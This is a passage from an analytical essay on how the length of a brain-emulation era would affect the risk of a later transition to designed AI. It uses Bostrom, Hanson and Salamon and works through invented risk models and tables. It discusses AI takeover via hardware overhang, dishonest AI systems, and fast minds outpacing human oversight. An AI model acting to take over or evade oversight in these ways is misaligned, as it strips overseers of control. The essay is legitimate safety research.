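Hanson allows that ems might speed up AI research enough to cut the era from ten doublings to five. In the model, this takes 33 times as much research effort if returns are proportional, or 44 times as much if they follow a square root. Starting from AI research's present share of the economy, that effort would cost about 3 to 4% of world output. An em economy could easily spend that much if its leading firms or governments were racing to build designed AI, so Hanson's limit of a factor of two looks too low.

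If Hanson is right about the remaining distance to designed AI and the growth rate, the measured returns therefore fit an era of several months better than one of a few hours or two years. A much shorter era would be plausible if designed AI were nearly finished when ems arrived. If it were six months away at today's pace, a hundredfold increase in effort with proportional returns would finish it in about two days, provided no experiment took longer than that.

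## What a short or long era would mean for the safety of the later transition

Designed AI would probably still arrive after ems, however long their era lasted. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts this as a serious drawback of developing ems first. Mature designed AI would make ems obsolete for nearly every purpose, but not the other way around. A world that starts with ems therefore goes through two dangerous changes instead of the one it would face if designed AI came first. These are the arrival of ems and then the second transition, from a world run by ems to one run by designed AI.

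The danger he has in mind is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. If the arrival of ems causes one with probability q, and the second transition with probability p, then:

total risk = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)

If q is 10% and p is 20%, the total risk is 28%. Going straight to designed AI at a risk of 25% would be safer, even though 25% is higher than the risk of either change in the em world.

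Ems might keep q low because people already know what human minds are like, and because ems might share human motives. Bostrom is not convinced, since a copy might have to be extremely accurate to preserve someone's motives, and people can be selfish and cruel. He also doubts that ems would necessarily make the change slower. *Superintelligence 27* even suggests an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress in emulation. The era's length can't affect q, because that danger comes at the start. It can affect p, and it determines how long the world is exposed to other dangers between the two transitions.

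### Why the second transition might be milder

Designed AI would have less of an advantage over ems than over today's humans, who think slowly and can't copy themselves. Ems also run on computers and might far outnumber biological humans. Bostrom expects this smaller gap to make the new AI easier to control, especially if most ems are copies of unusually able people. McCluskey's review of *The Age of Em* raises the possibility that ems with higher IQs would handle the risks of superintelligent software better. McCluskey notes that Hanson treats this as unlikely to matter but offers no advice on what to do about a modest chance of a huge risk.

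Faster hardware would also be less of a threat to ems than to humans. When computers double in speed, an AI program can run twice as fast, and humans fall further behind. Ems would speed up too, as Salamon points out in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman.

The project that made the first ems might also have time to spare. Bostrom imagines one that is six months ahead of its nearest rival and runs its ems at 100,000 times human speed. Those ems could work on controlling AI for 50,000 years of their own time before facing competition from other ems. Salamon uses the United States' four-year lead in building the atomic bomb, which would give 4,000 years to ems running at 1,000 times human speed. These figures depend almost entirely on speed. At five times human speed, the highest forecast in the 2026 memo on emulation for hardware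 like today's, the two leads would give ems two and a half years and twenty years.

A longer era doesn't by itself extend a leader's advantage over its rivals. The rivals catch up after six months whether designed AI is one year away or ten, unless the leader takes control of them first. Bostrom thinks a leader that did so could give its researchers as much time as they wanted.

But an em era would also build an enormous stock of computers, and designed AI could run on them. Bostrom calls this spare computing power a hardware overhang, and expects it to make a takeover by AI faster and harder to contain. On the 2026 memo's figures, the hardware for each early em could run over a thousand copies of a leading AI model. If distillation had first shrunk the ems, the hardware for each one would run only two to four copies, and the sudden change would be far smaller. A longer era could make the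 second transition less explosive, by giving engineers more time to make ems efficient, or more explosive, because ten doublings of the economy could multiply the stock of computers a thousandfold.

Bostrom concludes that the AI transition would probably be safer in a world that already had ems, but that the total risk of both transitions is very unclear. He thinks developing ems first should appeal only to people who are quite pessimistic about humans managing designed AI on their own.

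### What more time could buy

The simplest benefit of a longer era is more time to think. In ten months, kilo-ems would live through about 830 years, far longer than anyone has spent studying how to control AI.

People could use some of that time to find out which ems to trust. Salamon describes repeatedly starting an em from the same saved state, testing how it behaves, and then giving it a carefully limited role. A group of such ems could be more predictable than any of its members. She adds that moral objections might prevent this. Those objections would be strong, because each test is part of somebody's life.

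A longer era would also give institutions time to settle. When ems first appeared, courts would have to decide who owns a copy, whether it can vote and who is liable for its mistakes. Rival governments would be unsure of their relative strength. If these problems made the early months the most dangerous, even a short era would include most of the danger, and extending it would add relatively little.

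A long era might also end gradually, as in Hanson's 2019 argument. If a system that does 1% of the economy's work turns out to be dishonest, ems can replace it and learn from the failure. But with no clear moment of transition, ems might discover a serious fault only after they depended on designed AI too much to switch it off.

### What more time could cost

War is the most obvious danger of a long era. In *Book Review*, Alexander describes an em that retires cheaply by slowing down to a thousandth of human speed. He expects it to die after a couple of minutes of its own time, or about 33 hours by the calendar, when somebody bombs the data centre. He is joking about the figure, but a slow mind would be exposed to many more of its neighbours' wars per year of its own life.

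An economy that grew a thousandfold would probably also produce new kinds of weapons. Some of them would threaten humans more than ems. An engineered virus can't infect an em, so ems would have less reason than humans to guard against one.

A long era could also change what ems care about. Salamon warns that competition can make values disappear, and points to an essay by Bostrom about a world where engineers can build job skills without the traits that normally accompany them. Sandberg refers to the same essay in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* and calls the danger an axiological existential threat, meaning that whatever gives humanity its value disappears even if civilisation continues. Employers could cause this by editing their ems, but ordinary selection could also cause it. Shulman expects competition to favour self-sacrificing groups of copies, and argues that these groups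 would also be better coordinated than others. The longer they competed, the more of the economy they could control.

Whether ems keep human values matters for the second transition because somebody has to choose what designed AI will do. If ems solved every technical problem of controlling AI but no longer cared about anything humans value, the AI would reliably pursue the wrong goals.

Saved copies offer some protection. An em society could store ems from its first day, restart them after the others had lived through what felt like centuries, and ask whether they approved of what the society had become. But this would help only if the ems in power listened to them. Salamon notes that a dictator could use the same technology to keep subjects' goals from changing, by restarting people from copies made when they were obedient.

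### The trade-off in numbers

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that delaying superintelligent AI tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks. Otherwise, delay tends to raise the total, because superintelligence could remove most of those other risks. An em era is such a delay, with its own set of other risks.

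Let T be the length of the era in years and h the danger of a catastrophe per year while it lasts. Let p(T) be the risk of the second transition after an era of that length. Once ems have arrived safely:

chance of survival = e^(−hT) × (1 − p(T))

A slightly longer era raises this chance only if:

−p′(T) ÷ (1 − p(T)) > h

Here p′(T) is the rate at which the transition risk changes as the era gets longer, and it is negative when preparation works. The left side is the proportional gain, per extra year, in the chance of getting through the transition. The right side is the chance of losing everything while waiting.

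Suppose, with invented numbers, that the second transition would carry a 40% risk if it came immediately, that each year of preparation halves this risk, and that h is 5% a year.

| Length of the era | Risk during the era | Risk of the second transition | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 year | 5% | 20% | 24% |
| 2.6 years | 12% | 7% | 18% |
| 5 years | 22% | 1% | 23% |
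| 10 years | 39% | 0.04% | 39% |

The best length is about 2.6 years. After that, each extra year adds more risk than the extra preparation removes, and a ten-year era is hardly safer than none. If the hazard rate h were above 0.46 a year, which means about a 37% chance of catastrophe in the first year, even a very short era would be worse than going straight to the second transition.

The same formula can include a gradual loss of human values. If the chance that ems still hold those values falls by 5% a year, the effect is the same as raising h from 5% to 10%. The best length drops to 1.7 years, and the combined risk at the best length rises from 18% to 26%.

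The example also shows why Bostrom's conclusion depends on pessimism about how humans would handle designed AI without ems. Suppose they would run the same 40% risk. An em era of the best length reduces that to 18%, so developing ems first is worthwhile even if their arrival carries a risk of up to about 27%. If humans would face only a 10% risk, the best era lasts seven months and reduces it to 9.4%. Developing ems first is then worthwhile only if their arrival carries a risk below 0.7%.

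Nobody has measured h or p(T) for ems, but *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works through a similar trade-off for an AI laboratory. The scenario uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if the laboratory develops its strongest AI at full speed over 18 months. Pausing for a year at the start and moving research computing to safety work cuts the risk to 15%. The benefit of an extra month falls as AI becomes more dangerous. From about month 16, an extra month adds more danger than it removes if safety research keeps its usual share of computing.

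Gan's laboratory already has a powerful AI when it pauses, while an em era might begin with designed AI still far from human level. This difference suggests that ems would gain most from a delay that began before they were running a dangerous AI. If they started the delay only after such an AI was widely used, delaying would itself be risky.

### Danger and preparation on em time

The formula can be applied in calendar time or in the subjective time of ems, which would pass 1,000 times faster for ems running at 1,000 times human speed. Fast ems could work out a theory of safe AI in very little calendar time because that work takes subjective time, but building computers and running long experiments would still take calendar time. The risks from earthquakes and from decisions by biological humans also depend on calendar time, while disputes between em governments could develop at em speed.

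The table repeats the invented example, but counts the 5% danger or the yearly halving of risk in either calendar years or years experienced by ems running at 1,000 times human speed.

| Preparation counted in | Danger counted in | Best length by the calendar | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | Calendar years | 2.6 years | 18% |
| Lived years | Lived years | 23 hours | 18% |
| Lived years | Calendar years | 4.5 days | 0.07% |
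| Calendar years | Lived years | None | 40% |

If preparation and danger both depend on lived time, faster thinking changes only the date. The ems still need 2.6 years of their own lives and face the same risks during them. Faster thinking makes the world safer only if it speeds up preparation more than danger. A forecast of "a year or two" is therefore compatible with ample preparation or with almost certain disaster, depending on whether each process runs on lived time or calendar time.

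The second possibility deserves more attention than Hanson's picture of a stable em society suggests. A ten-month era at 1,000 times human speed would have a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe only if the risk per year experienced by the emulations were about one in 8,000. Humanity has had nuclear weapons for about 80 years, far too short a time to show that any society with such weapons can be that safe.

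In a 2016 comment under Alexander's review, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, described a scenario he called gloomy. He expected ems to create designed AI after about two years, and thought the result would depend on who made it and how much effort they put into safety. Because ems run so much faster than humans, he wrote, safety would be less of a burden for them. But they would be competing fiercely with other ems, some of whom would have been altered to have strange and unethical values.

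For a team running at 1,000 times human speed, a safety check that takes a year of its own time would delay a project by less than nine hours of calendar time. That delay matters little to a firm waiting for a factory to open or a human customer to reply, but it would give a rival running at the same speed a year of its own time to get ahead. Kokotajlo's point about the burden of safety work therefore applies mainly to a leader without close rivals, or to ems who have agreed to wait for one another.

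### Why the era is short matters

A one-month era could happen because designed AI was nearly finished when ems arrived, or because ems did ten years' worth of research in that month. The risks could be very different in these two cases.

Bostrom makes a related argument about improving human intelligence. Smarter people might build dangerous AI sooner, but if they do so only because all thinking is faster, they could do just as much safety research first. He adds that controlling AI may depend more on foresight and theory than building it does, so greater intelligence might help more with controlling AI than with building it.

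An invented example shows how much the speed of safety research could matter. In it, an initial risk of 40% halves with each year's worth of safety research at today's pace. If designed AI is a month away and ems don't speed up safety research, the risk falls only to 38%. If ems do ten years' worth of AI research in that month and safety research speeds up by the same factor of 120, the risk falls to 0.04%. If safety research speeds up only twelvefold, ems complete one year's worth of it and the risk falls to 20%.

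Safety research could easily speed up less. Researchers now learn a great deal by testing AI systems, as the Anthropic agents did, though Bostrom thought trial and error would play little part in safety research. If ems can learn the most important lessons only from an AI that is almost finished, centuries of earlier work may help less than a few weeks of work at the end.

Gan tests a version of this in which safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months, and half of what researchers learn at the start is out of date by the end. The best time to begin a year's pause then moves from the first day to the tenth month. Waiting until then cuts the risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for a pause at the start. In this scenario, pausing for a year matters much more than when the pause starts. But the scenario assumes that half the early knowledge stays useful, whereas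 ems might spend centuries of lived time studying kinds of AI that nobody ends up building.

Funding could also limit safety work. A project that gives a tenth of its ems to safety does one year of safety research for every nine years spent making AI more capable, however fast the ems run. If competition pushed that share down to a hundredth, running the ems faster would not raise it. The share of ems working on safety may matter as much as the length of their era.

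### What biological humans could do

If the era lasted a year or two, biological humans would have almost no chance to supervise events as they happened. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would experience eleven months while a human official slept for eight hours, and almost six weeks during a one-hour meeting. If a parliament took a year to pass a law, the em would live through a thousand years before the law took effect.

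Humans could become rich in that time, because their savings might grow with the economy. Ten doublings would turn $10,000 into about $10 million. They could spend some of this on ems to represent them, perhaps copies of people they trusted. But a human who read a daily report from each em would hear from it only once every 2.7 years of the em's life, and would have to rely on other ems to notice if one changed sides. Alexander suggests that retired ems could be useful allies, since they would also be slow and live on savings. But they would have the same difficulty keeping up with faster ems.

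Human influence would be greatest before the era started. Salamon argues that because ems would be fairly familiar minds, people could design much of the safety system in advance. The rules would then have to keep working with little human help. In ten months, ems running at 1,000 times human speed would live through more than three times as many years as the US constitution has been in force, and humans would have very few opportunities to amend the rules.

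If ems ran at only five times human speed, they would experience a ten-year era as fifty years. Human courts and elections would be slow by em standards but still usable. The speed of ems therefore matters more for human oversight than the calendar length of their era.

Humans might also face dangers that ems don't. In Caplan's example, the chance of ems seizing human property was about 40% per calendar year. If humans losing everything they owned counted as a catastrophe, that risk alone would raise h to about 0.5 a year, and having no em era at all would be the better option in the invented example. Kokotajlo thought humans could survive the second transition if most factions respected the spirit of the law as well as its letter, and if at least one superintelligence had decent values, since it would spend something on keeping them alive.

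Some people would have a personal reason to want the second transition soon. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist. He finds that they should often accept even a high risk of catastrophe, because they will otherwise die and superintelligence might save them. In many of his models, the best plan is to reach human-level designed AI quickly and then pause briefly. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise finds that a risk of a few percent can easily be a reasonable gamble for humanity, and warns that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

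This argument gives humans little reason to hurry through an em era of a year or two, because fewer than one person in a hundred dies in an ordinary year. It would matter much more if the era lasted decades. Ems don't age biologically, so they could wait longer, but those who faced deletion at the end of a task might accept almost any risk for a different future.

### If the era has zero length

If designed AI comes first, humans avoid the risks of an em transition and an em era but also miss the benefits. They have to manage the arrival of designed AI at human speed, with their own researchers and whatever help they can get from existing AI systems. Any plan that leaves the hardest safety work for ems to finish would fail completely in this case.

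An era of a few hours could be worse, because the world would take the risk of creating ems and then face designed AI almost at once. At 1,000 times human speed, ten hours would give ems fourteen months to prepare, which might make a real difference if they only needed to think. At five times human speed, they would have about two days.
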